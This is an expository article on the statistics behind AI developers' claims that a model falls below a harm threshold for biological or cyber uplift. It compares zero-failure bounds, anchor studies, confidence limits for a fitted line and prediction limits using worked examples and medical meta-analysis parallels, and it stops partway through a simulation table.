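# Upper bounds for claiming that an AI model falls below a harm threshold

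## What the claim asserts and what it is inferred from

An inability claim is a statement that an AI model lacks the capability to cause a stated harm at or above a stated level. Developers make such claims when they release a model, most often about biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The claims matter because a model that cannot do the harm needs no safeguards against it. To support one, a developer needs an upper bound, which is a figure computed from test results that the model's true potential for harm is unlikely to exceed. The bound must lie below the harm threshold, the level that counts as harmful, or the results do not rule out the harm. Several methods can be used to compute an upper bound from the same results, and they can give bounds on opposite sides of the threshold.

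The term comes from work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting and are already used in aviation and nuclear power. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual steps of an inability argument. A red team, which plays the attacker, lists the ways someone could cause the harm with the model. It then designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out the listed attacks. The model must then fail these tasks, even after training aimed at making it succeed. The developer must also argue that this training brings out what the model can do, that the model will not become more capable while in use, and that the red team thinks up attacks about as well as real attackers would.

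The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked the scheme out for cyberattacks. Its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* goes from a risk (who attacks what, and how) to proxy tasks, and from those to tests. AISI also says that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because it becomes less certain that the tests represent the real capability and that the threshold is in the right place. An upper bound can quantify the part of that fall in confidence that comes from limited data.

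A testable claim specifies the people who would use the model, the harm, the comparison and the level. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) fixes these before a study begins. The users have only a little technical education, the harm is an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and the comparison is with what similar people manage with a search engine. The framework measures uplift, the extra success people have with the model's help. The paper's own study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

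### Why the claim needs an upper bound, and a one-sided one

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the developer Reflection tested whether its Beam model helps novices plan how to make a biological weapon more than Kimi K3, another developer's model, does. Reflection concluded that, given the small sample and a significant outlier, neither model offers material uplift. But a small sample with an outlier widens the range of uplifts that fit the data, which weakens the case for a claim as strong as "no material uplift". A comparison between two models also cannot show, by itself, how much either one adds to what a person could do with neither.

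An evaluator makes the same mistake by reading "no significant difference" as "no harm". An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out an uplift of zero. An inability claim requires data that rule out an uplift as large as the threshold, and a study can easily fail to rule out either. Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with language models from summer 2023 and others with only the internet. The difference in the plans' viability was far from significant (p = 0.64), but with so few teams, the study could have missed a considerable true difference.

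In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) ask for equivalence tests in place of such findings. In an equivalence test, the researcher first states the largest effect that would not matter and then checks whether the data exclude anything larger. The standard version consists of two one-sided tests, one for effects that are too high and one for effects that are too low. An inability claim needs only the first. That test assumes that the model is at or above the threshold unless the evidence shows otherwise.

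That is also why the bound should be one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval splits its 5% chance of error equally between true values above the interval and true values below it. The error below is harmless here, because a model weaker than the interval suggests is still under the threshold. A one-sided 95% upper limit assigns the whole 5% to true values above the limit, so it is lower than the top of the two-sided 95% interval and ordinarily equals the top of a two-sided 90% interval. The two-sided 95% interval is more cautious only because its top is ordinarily a 97.5% upper limit, and an evaluator who wants that level of confidence should ask for it openly.

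### From test trials to a success rate

To get from a test result to a claim about harm, evaluators first infer from a limited number of trials how often the model would succeed on tasks of that kind, then infer from that success rate how much harm the model could help cause. Statistical theory fully covers the first inference, at least when the trials are independent.

Suppose a model attempts n independent trials of a dangerous task and fails every one. Let p be its true success rate. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The exact 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

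(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were above the upper limit, n clean trials in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. Ten clean trials give an upper limit of 26%, and twenty give 14%. A limit of 5% takes at least 59 clean trials (58 leave it at 5.03%), and a limit of 1% takes 299. For all but small n, the formula is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the bound for zero successes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983. A two-sided interval would replace the 5% in the formula with 2.5%, which raises the number of clean trials needed for a 5% limit from 59 to 72.

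The 95% describes the method. An evaluator who uses it repeatedly will set the limit below the true rate at most 5% of the time. A particular model's true rate does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being below its limit, because that probability also depends on how common dangerous models were to begin with.

Requiring zero successes often prevents an evaluator from making the claim about a model that really is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 1%, well under a threshold of 5%, gets through 59 trials without a success only 55% of the time. An evaluator who wants to allow one success and still claim a rate of at most 5% has to run 93 trials. The power of the test is the chance that the evaluator can make the claim when it is true, and small evaluations have low power. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference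 ICML in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a negative claim as the question of whether k successes in n trials justify concluding that the true rate is below a safety threshold. They derive exact tests and power curves for this question. Applying them to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings used too few trials to have adequate power at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply.

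Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe a sequential test, which checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is strong enough. It needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. They also explain why claims about several capabilities require more trials. If an evaluator clears five capabilities separately, each with a 5% risk of error, the risk of clearing at least one wrongly can be as high as 25%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk by five, which raises the number of clean trials needed for a 5% limit on the success rate from 59 to 90. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections of this kind can hide real risks, but their warning concerns tests for uplift, where a correction makes uplift harder to find. In a test for the absence of a capability, the correction makes it harder to conclude that the capability is absent.

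All this applies only to tasks like those in the test, attempted in the same way. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept that a model's score on some questions from a standard set predicts its score on others from the same set. They deny that tests can establish an upper bound on what a model is able to do, because better tools or prompts may let it do more. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws in one benchmark. After other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% with a single attempt at each flaw and 100% with several. No number of trials with the poorer tools would have revealed this ability. An upper limit on p therefore applies to the model only as the evaluators used it.

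### From a success rate to harm

Evaluators use proxy tasks because they cannot test for the harm itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an amateur building a bioweapon with an AI system's help. Nobody can run that experiment, but evaluators can test whether a model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on the subject. Even an exact success rate on a proxy task does not measure the amount of harm. More trials of the same kind can narrow the uncertainty about the rate, but estimating harm from it requires a different kind of measurement.

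The choice of measurement can greatly affect an estimate of uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate on biological tasks done at a computer as novices with only the internet. The review's evidence on laboratory work is mixed, so using the figure from the computer tasks as an estimate of uplift in the laboratory could be badly wrong.

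The remedy is to measure the outcome of concern directly, or as directly as ethics and safety allow, for at least a few models. Such a measurement is an anchor study, and a model that has both an anchor study and a score on the quick, inexpensive test is an anchor. With several anchors, one can fit a relation between the quick-test score and the outcome, then use it to estimate the outcome for a new model that has only a quick-test score.

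Anchor studies do not measure harm either. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists how a laboratory trial with a larger effect would change their estimate of the chance that humans cause a large disease outbreak in 2028. If 25% of novices succeeded with a language model and 5% without, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A five-fold uplift in the laboratory would therefore roughly double their estimate of the risk. A harm threshold expressed as uplift depends on a judgement of this sort, and an upper bound on the uplift does not account for error in that judgement.

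### What an anchor costs and how uncertain it is

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone through hands-on tasks that model the steps of work with viruses. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to both the internet and the leading language models of the time, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

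The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with language models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by two and a half. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It gave an uplift of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals have the same upper limit by coincidence.) People with language models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish it.

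The trial was well planned. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to succeed, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Outside experts did not predict these rates either. The median forecast that Parry and colleagues collected beforehand was 12% without language models and 27% with them, so expert judgement would have been a poor substitute for the anchor.

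Whether this result supports an inability claim depends on whether the claim is stated as a difference or a ratio. The difference between the two rates, 5.2% minus 6.6%, is −1.4 percentage points. By the usual normal approximation, which is rough with so few successes, its standard error is 3.8 points and its one-sided 95% upper limit is about 5 points. The trial would therefore support a developer who had claimed "less than 10 points of uplift on this sequence", but not one who had claimed "less than a doubling", because even the one-sided upper limit on the ratio is above 2. An evaluator who chooses between the two scales after seeing the result can thus often determine the conclusion.

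The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. That is comparable to the cost of creating some leading biology benchmarks. The trial also took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The post's author, who helped to run the trial, therefore proposes perhaps two such trials a year, with the results helping to validate the benchmarks that developers can run on every model in between. At that pace, collecting six anchors would take three years if each trial tested one model. Testing a second model in the same trial adds little to the cost once the participants are there. But the anchors would then share a control group, and if that group happened to do badly, every uplift measured in the trial would be too high.

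Smaller studies are quicker but much noisier. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested ten participants, five in each group, in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Three of five succeeded with the internet alone and four of five with an AI model, an uplift of 20 points. Counting only first attempts, one participant succeeded with the internet alone and three with the model, an uplift of 40 points. The researchers say their pilot was too small for statistical conclusions. Of the nine public uplift studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four give no sample size, and another had eight people per group.

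Hong and colleagues' trial is also not an obvious anchor for any one model. Participants could use any model from three developers and switch between them, and they received two new ones partway through. The result therefore applies to that pool of models, used by novices with a few hours of training in using them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating every single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that some failures followed from wrong advice where manual skill was not involved. Newer models no longer make several of those mistakes. The low uplift in 2025 was thus partly due to the models of that year, and applying the result to a later model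 requires some relation between how capable a model is and how much it helps.

### Fitting a line to the anchors

Vaccaro and colleagues propose such a relation. They would regress uplift on scores from public benchmarks, estimate the uplift of each new minor version from its scores alone, and keep human trials for spot checks and for cases in which the estimate passes a set threshold. With one cheap score the relation is a straight line:

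uplift = a + b × (score − average score) + error.

Least squares picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors over the anchors. The proposal compares the estimate itself with the threshold. But a model's actual value can be higher than its estimate, so the relation needs some allowance for that.

In an invented example, six models each have a score from 0 to 100 on an inexpensive test and an anchor study that measured uplift in success rate, in percentage points.

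| Cheap score | Measured uplift | Uplift on the line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 30 | 16.5 | 12.5 | +4 |
| 40 | 13.5 | 17.5 | −4 |
| 50 | 18.5 | 22.5 | −4 |
| 60 | 31.5 | 27.5 | +4 |
| 70 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 0 |

The average score is 45 and the average uplift is 20. The line of best fit is uplift = 20 + 0.5 × (score − 45), so ten more points of score go with five more points of uplift. The squared errors add up to 64. Dividing by the degrees of freedom, 6 − 2 = 4, gives 16, and the square root of that is the scatter, s = 4 points. Dividing by the number of anchors, six, would understate the typical error, because the line's height and slope were both fitted to those anchors.

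The line accounts for 87% of the variation in uplift among the anchors (R² = 0.87), which is a strong relation by the standards of the field. Vaccaro and colleagues give, as an example requirement, that a proxy task explain more than 25% of the variation in tasks it was not fitted to. A proxy that just met this requirement would leave errors 87% as large as those from guessing the average every time. R² can show that a proxy score is useful, but the size of the allowance depends on s.

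With only four degrees of freedom, s is an imprecise estimate. If the errors are normally distributed, the six anchors give a 95% confidence interval for the true scatter of 2.4 to 11.5 points.

The scatter has two parts. First, models with the same score on the cheap test differ in how much they help people, for instance because one explains itself better to beginners. Second, each anchor study measures its model's uplift with some noise, because another group of participants would have done a little better or worse. If the two parts are independent, their squares add. With a total scatter of 4 points and noise of 3 points in each study, the real differences between models account for √(16 − 9), or about 2.6 points. Separating the two parts requires the standard error of each study or repeated studies of the same model, not just the six pairs of numbers.

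Studies are rarely repeated, but the list that Vaccaro and colleagues compiled includes a near repetition. Anthropic's report on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives an uplift of 2.1 times for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons. A later Anthropic report gives 1.5 times for the same model on a task with the same description. A difference between models therefore cannot explain the gap.

The distinction matters because the inability claim is about what the model does for people, not about the result another noisy study would get. A scatter of 4 points is also a favorable assumption for the method. In a pass-or-fail trial with 76 people per group, where 20% succeed without the model and 50% with it, the noise alone is about 7 points. Reducing the noise to 4 points would take more than 250 people per group, and any real differences between models would still add to the scatter. Anchors of the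 kind researchers have run so far would scatter more than those in the table.

The model being judged has a proxy score of 60 and no anchor study of its own. Its estimated uplift is 20 + 0.5 × 15 = 27.5 points, and the harm threshold is 40. All the anchors are below the threshold. The highest measured uplift is 32.5, and the line reaches 40 only at a score of 85, beyond every anchor. This is usual for claims of inability, because once studies find a model above the threshold, its developer argues from safeguards instead. The available anchors therefore tend to come from models below the threshold, and the data contain no example of the proxy score that a dangerous model gets. The estimate is 12.5 points below the threshold, a little more than three times the scatter. Whether that is enough depends on what the bound has to cover: the average of all models that score 60, this one model, or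 nearly every model that the developer would clear by the same rule.

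## The view that a bound on the average relation is enough

The lowest of the candidate bounds covers only the average outcome of all models with a given cheap score. Statisticians call it the confidence limit for the mean. The true line may run higher than the line fitted to six anchors, and the limit allows for that error alone. For a model with the score x₀ it is

upper limit = estimate + t × s × √h, with h = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx.

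The estimate is the height of the fitted line at x₀, s is the scatter, n is the number of anchors and x̄ is their average score. Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the anchor scores from x̄. The standard error of the fit, s√h, is the typical error in the height of the line at x₀.

The two parts of h come from the errors in the two quantities that least squares estimates, the average outcome and the slope. The line passes through the average outcome of the n anchors, which has a standard error of s/√n, and this gives the 1/n. The slope has a standard error of s/√Sxx, and its effect on the line grows with the distance from the average score, which gives the second part. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their squares add. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom and accounts for s being an estimate. For a one-sided 95% limit with six anchors,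 t is 2.13, compared with 1.64 if the scatter were known exactly.

In the example, Sxx is 1,750 and the model being judged has a score of 60. The error in the line's height at the average score is 4/√6, or 1.63 points. The error in the slope is 0.096, which comes to 1.43 points over a distance of 15 from the average score. Adding the two errors in quadrature gives 2.17 points. This equals 4√h, where h is 0.167 + 0.129 = 0.295. Multiplying 2.17 by 2.13 gives an allowance of 4.6 points. The limit is 27.5 + 4.6 = 32.1, almost 8 points below the threshold of 40, so the model passes.

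### When the average is the right thing to bound

Some claims are about averages. A government might ask how much the models that score around 60, taken as a group, help novices. If novices chose among these models without regard to which one helps most, the average uplift would determine how many more of them succeed. But an inability claim is about one model. People who intend harm can also look for the most helpful model, in which case the average understates the danger even from the group.

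A better argument for the limit is that all the scatter around the line might be noise in the anchor studies. If the cheap score fully determined a model's uplift, every model's true uplift would lie on the true line, and a limit for the line would also be a limit for the model. The scatter could plausibly all be noise, because the noise in a realistic trial can exceed the entire scatter in the example.

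METR's time horizon shows how the method of measurement can add to the scatter. The horizon is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It does not measure harm, but it is expensive to measure, and people often infer it from cheaper scores. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So part of a model's distance from a fitted line can come from how its horizon was calculated. However,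 this error bends the relation for every model in the same range, so adding more anchors does not average it out.

If each study in the example had a standard error of 4 points, noise alone could explain all the scatter. But the 95% interval for the true scatter reached 11.5 points, and with 4 points of noise, scatter that large would imply real differences of almost 11 points. Six anchors are therefore too few to show whether the scatter is only noise.

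The limit also has two practical advantages. It gives a usable answer with few anchors, when more demanding bounds may be too wide to clear any model of interest. It also depends less on the shape of the errors than a bound for a single new case, which depends strongly on normality. Penn State's course text *SLR Estimation & Prediction* says the limit's formula works when the errors are only roughly normal, and in large samples even when they are far from normal. Six anchors are not a large sample, though, so the second advantage is small when anchors are few, which is when the first matters most.

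### How drug regulators use the same limit

Drug regulators use a limit of this kind to set shelf lives. Under the FDA's *Q1E Evaluation of Stability Data* (2004), a shelf life should hold for all future batches, and a manufacturer may establish it from as few as three batches. The manufacturer fits a line to the decline in the drug's content over time and works out when the content could fall below the permitted level.

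PQRI (2009), a drug-quality institute, summarizes the procedure. The manufacturer first tests whether the batches differ in their starting content or rate of decline. If the test finds no difference, the shelf life ends when the one-sided 95% limit for the average line reaches the permitted level. If the batches do differ, the manufacturer uses the shortest of their individual shelf lives. Regulators thus accept the limit for the average only after a test with a significance level of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.05, which makes it more likely to detect real differences between batches. An AI developer with one study per model and no standard errors cannot run an equivalent test.

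Even with that check, the rule has critics. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Area Confidence Set Optimality for Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Percentiles*, point out that a limit on the average line requires only half of the individual tablets to contain enough of the drug on the expiry date, while patients would expect a much larger share, such as 90%. They prefer to bound a percentile of the tablets, and they cite earlier work that found the official method can overestimate shelf life.

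### What happens as anchors accumulate

The same objection applies to AI models if the scatter is real. With more anchors, both parts of h shrink towards zero and the limit approaches the line. About half of all models lie above the line, so a 95% limit for the average would then fail for about half of them.

The problem is already visible with six anchors. The limit reaches the threshold of 40 at a score of about 72, so 72 is the cut-off, the highest score an evaluator using this limit would clear. The estimate there is 33.5, which is 6.5 points below the threshold. The standard error for one new model is s√(1 + h), where the 1 accounts for the model's own distance from the line, and at a score of 72 it is 5.0 points. The 6.5-point gap is 1.29 times this standard error, and a t distribution with four degrees of freedom exceeds 1.29 about 13% of the time. An evaluator who believed the method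 carried a 5% risk would therefore be accepting a risk of about 13% at the cut-off.

The following table repeats the same six scores to make larger sets of anchors and keeps s at 4.

| Anchors | Cut-off | Chance that a model at the cut-off exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 72 | 13% |
| 24 | 79 | 24% |
| 60 | 81 | 32% |
| Unlimited | 85 | 50% |

More studies make the line more certain, but they do not reduce how far individual models fall from it. As studies are added, the rule clears models with higher scores, so the risk at the cut-off rises. This is a stronger objection to the rule than to its verdict on the model with a score of 60, which is well below the cut-off and has only about a 3% chance of exceeding the threshold.

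These figures are based on the assumption that all the scatter comes from real differences between models with the same score. If it were all noise, the risk at the six-anchor cut-off would be the intended 5%. If the studies had 3 points of noise each, leaving real differences of 2.6 points, the risk would be roughly 9%. The limit is therefore too low to the extent that models with the same score really differ.

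The confusion is also common outside AI, and UT Austin's *Using confidence intervals when prediction intervals are needed* treats it as a standard mistake in statistics. Penn State's text gives an example using skin cancer deaths across the United States. At 40 degrees north, the 95% interval for the average death rate spans 11 deaths per 10 million people, while the interval for a single location at that latitude spans 78.

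### Why a high R² does not help

R² measures the scatter relative to how far apart the anchors are, so even when the fit looks close, a new model can lie several points above the line. If the anchor scores in the example were 20 points apart instead of 10, with the same slope and errors, R² would rise from 0.87 to 0.96. The scatter would still be 4 points, and a new model would be just as likely to lie 5 points above the line. An evaluator can raise R² by including some very weak models and some very strong ones.

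R² also contains no information about the threshold. The risk that a model exceeds the threshold depends on how large the gap between its estimate and the threshold is relative to the scatter. Even with an R² of 0.99, a model whose estimate is exactly at the threshold has an even chance of exceeding it.

Yet fitted relations in AI often come with an R² and little else. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, for each of 179 models. To make the score easier to interpret, they mapped it to METR's time horizon. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models that had both figures and used the rest for validation. The result was

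horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

An increase of 0.19 in C doubles the horizon, and the map puts GPT-5, which scores 2.65, at about three hours. The map's R² is 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for maps based on single benchmarks. Ho and colleagues distrust the R² of 0.97 they found for one mathematics benchmark, because it came from only about ten models and high correlations are easy to get with so few.

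An R² of 0.85 can leave large errors for individual models. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists 19 models with horizons from 4 minutes to 12 hours. If the horizons behind Ho and colleagues' map were as spread out as these, the typical error would be a factor of 1.9. If the errors were also normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, about one model in twenty would have a horizon more than three times its estimate.

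Ho and colleagues also used the map to forecast a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval comes from uncertainty in how fast capability scores are rising, which they put at 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. Starting from GPT-5's score, three years of growth at those rates gives 2.6 and 30 weeks if the map is treated as exact. The interval therefore leaves out the error in the fitted line and the scatter around it.

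Later accounts simplify the relation further. The research institute Epoch AI, which publishes an index based on this method, writes that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* says that the correlation with horizons gives the scores "some indirect grounding". Neither a slope nor a correlation measures how far a single model may be from its estimate.

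### Bands around a fitted curve

Donahue forecast the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR had not yet measured. A line fitted to 14 recent models, with an R² of 0.977, put it at about 16 hours. The chart has a shaded 90% bootstrap band. To make such a band, an analyst draws 14 models at random from the 14, allowing duplicates, refits the line, and repeats this several hundred times. The middle 90% of the lines form the band. The band shows how much the line depends on which models happened to be available, so it is another way of bounding the average.

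Donahue gives a second range, 14.5 to 21.5 hours, as a 90% interval for the Mythos prediction. It comes from refitting the line to random subsets of the models, so it also leaves out how far Mythos itself might be from the line. Donahue also left out each model in turn and predicted it from the others, which is closer to what a reader needs. The median error was 9%, but half the errors were larger than that, and a safety claim depends on the large ones.

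Donahue's published data have a scatter of 0.172 on the natural-log scale, a typical error of about 19%. At Mythos's score, the one-sided 95% upper limit calculated from these data is 19.7 hours for the average and 23.4 hours for one new model.

Three of the 14 models, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, have measured horizons above the 95% limit for the average at their scores. If the limit held for individual models, we would expect fewer than one model above it. For Opus 4.6, the line gives 9.0 hours, the limit is 10.3 and METR measured 12.0. Noise could explain this, since METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. But METR tests the models on largely the same tasks, so an unrepresentative set of tasks could push all the horizons up or down together. The confidence limit does not allow for such a shift because it assumes independent errors.

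It also assumes that the chosen curve has the right shape. Donahue fitted six kinds of curve to all 19 models, with R² between 0.906 and 0.978. The curves' forecasts for Mythos ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours, and the curve with the highest R² gave the lowest forecast.

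## The view that the bound must cover the model being judged

A bound for the model itself must allow for both the error in the line and the model's own distance from it. Statisticians call this a prediction limit.

The argument for this view is that an inability claim concerns one model. If that model helps novices 15 points more than other models with the same score do, an accurate estimate of the average does not justify the claim. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, show how widely individual results can vary around the same average. They took eight medical trials with closely matching results and constructed 80 artificial trials with widely different ones. The two sets had the same average effect, and also the same standard error, because the larger number of trials offset the larger differences. A reader who saw only the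 average and its confidence interval could not tell the sets apart, even though the effect in the artificial trials varied in direction as well as size.

### Deriving the limit

Let σ be the true scatter, the standard deviation of models' outcomes around the true line. The new model's outcome differs from its estimate for two reasons: the model has its own distance from the true line, with variance σ², and the fitted line has an error in its height, with variance σ²h, where h is the same as in the limit for the mean. The fitted line depends only on the anchors, so the two errors are independent and their variances add:

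variance of (outcome − estimate) = σ² + σ²h = σ²(1 + h).

The evaluator does not know σ and uses s in its place. If the errors are normal, the difference between outcome and estimate, divided by s√(1 + h), follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The one-sided 95% prediction limit is therefore

upper limit = estimate + t × s × √(1 + h).

For the model with a score of 60, h is 0.295, so s√(1 + h) is 4 × 1.138, or 4.55 points. Multiplying by 2.13 gives an allowance of 9.7 points and a limit of 27.5 + 9.7 = 37.2. The model still passes, but by less than 3 points, compared with almost 8 with the limit for the mean.

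The model's own distance from the line contributes 16 of the 20.7 squared points of variance under the root, and adding anchors does not reduce that part. If the evaluator had 24 anchors, with each of the original six scores repeated four times, and s were still 4, the limit would be 34.6. With unlimited anchors it would be 34.1, which is above the line by 1.64 times the scatter. The prediction limit thus avoids the main fault of the limit for the mean, because the risk at the cut-off stays at 5% as anchors are added, provided that the assumptions hold.

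### What the 95% refers to

Over many repetitions of the whole procedure, a new model's outcome is below the limit 95% of the time. In each repetition, the evaluator would draw six new anchors, fit a line, calculate the limit for a score of 60, and draw a new model with that score. An actual evaluator has only one set of anchors, and the chance that a new model's outcome exceeds the limit from that set can be well above or below 5%.

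If the fitted line in the example is exactly right and the true scatter is 4 points, a model with a score of 60 has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 37.2. If the true scatter is instead 8 points, which the six anchors do not rule out, the chance is 11%. Of all the sets of six anchors that could have arisen, about 73% would give a limit with a risk below 5%, and about 16% would give one with a risk above 10%. The average risk is 5% because many limits that are higher than necessary offset a few that are much too low.

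Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, found the same lopsided pattern in simulated medical meta-analyses, which combined the results of 3 to 100 studies. They calculated the share of true effects that each prediction interval covered. In one scenario with five studies and large real differences between studies, 60% of the 95% intervals from one method covered more than 99% of the true effects. The method's average coverage was still close to 95% because a few of its intervals covered only 20% to 60%. Most individual intervals came close to 95% coverage only when the number of studies was very large, such as 100.

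This matters for how developers describe their results. *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses* (Guddat, Grouven and colleagues, 2012) describes the prediction interval as a region expected to contain about 95% of the true effects. Mátrai and colleagues object that readers will take such wording to apply to the particular interval reported, when it holds only on average.

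Whether an average is good enough depends on who relies on it. A regulator who receives claims from many developers, each with its own anchors and one new model, can reasonably treat the 95% as a long-run success rate. A developer who uses the same six anchors to clear one model after another cannot, because an unlucky set of anchors affects every decision. A guarantee for a given set requires a higher bound, called the tolerance limit.

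### A study's result and the model's true uplift

Because s includes study noise, the limit of 37.2 applies to the result of a new anchor study of the model, if that study were as noisy as the earlier ones. The inability claim, however, is about the model's true uplift.

Higgins and colleagues consider the true effect usually the more relevant one to predict, because a limit for a study's result depends on the size of the study. The example shows how odd the consequences can be. If the scatter includes 3 points of study noise, as before, 9 of the 16 units of variance are noise and 7 are real. If the developer planned a smaller study with 6 points of noise, the limit for its result would be

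27.5 + 2.13 × √(7 + 36 + 4.7) = 42.2.

This is above the threshold, although nothing about the model has changed.

To bound the true uplift, the evaluator removes the new study's noise and keeps everything else. The model's true uplift varies around the line with a variance of 7. The error in the line still has a variance of 16h, because noise in the anchor studies shifted the fitted line. The bound is

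27.5 + 2.13 × √(7 + 16h) = 27.5 + 2.13 × 3.42 = 34.8.

This bound is only approximate. The t distribution would be exact if the whole variance under the root were a multiple of s², but the evaluator has subtracted a fixed 9 from it. If the true scatter is 4 points and the noise is 3, a bound calculated this way fails about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

Nearly four-fifths of the failures occur when the six anchors happen to show a scatter below 3 points, the level of the known noise. This would happen in 31% of all sets of six. Subtracting the noise variance of 9 then gives a negative variance, which the evaluator has to replace with zero. The bound shrinks to the limit for the mean, as if models with the same score never differed.

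Using 37.2 as a bound on the true uplift errs on the safe side. Under the same assumptions, the true uplift exceeds it only 2.4% of the time. The evaluator also does not need to know how much of the scatter is noise and how much reflects real differences. With six anchors, avoiding that requirement raises the bound by a modest 2.4 points, from 34.8 to 37.2.

### How these bounds perform with few studies

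Medical statisticians face the same problem when they combine a few trials of a treatment and want to know how well it would work somewhere new. In the standard model, called a random-effects meta-analysis, the true effect differs from study to study around an average, with a variance called τ² (tau squared). Each study measures its own true effect with noise of roughly known size. Higgins and colleagues proposed this prediction interval for the true effect in a new study:

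average ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the average and the evaluator estimates both terms under the root. The bound of 34.8 has the same structure, with the fitted line in place of the average, 7 in place of τ² and 16h in place of SE².

For k studies, Higgins and colleagues use a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the k − 1 left after estimating the average. Applying this to the example gives three degrees of freedom instead of four, which raises the multiplier from 2.13 to 2.35 and the bound from 34.8 to 35.6. Mátrai and colleagues find no convincing theoretical basis for this choice, so its performance has to be assessed by simulation.

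Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, ran such a simulation. For each combination of settings, they generated 10,000 meta-analyses, calculated a 95% prediction interval from each, drew the true effect of one new study and checked whether the interval contained it. The table gives the percentage of standard intervals that contained the new study's true effect when all studies were the same size.

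| Real variance ÷ noise variance | 3 studies | 5 studies | 7 studies | 10 studies | 100 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 92.8 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 94.9 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 95.0 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 91.5 |

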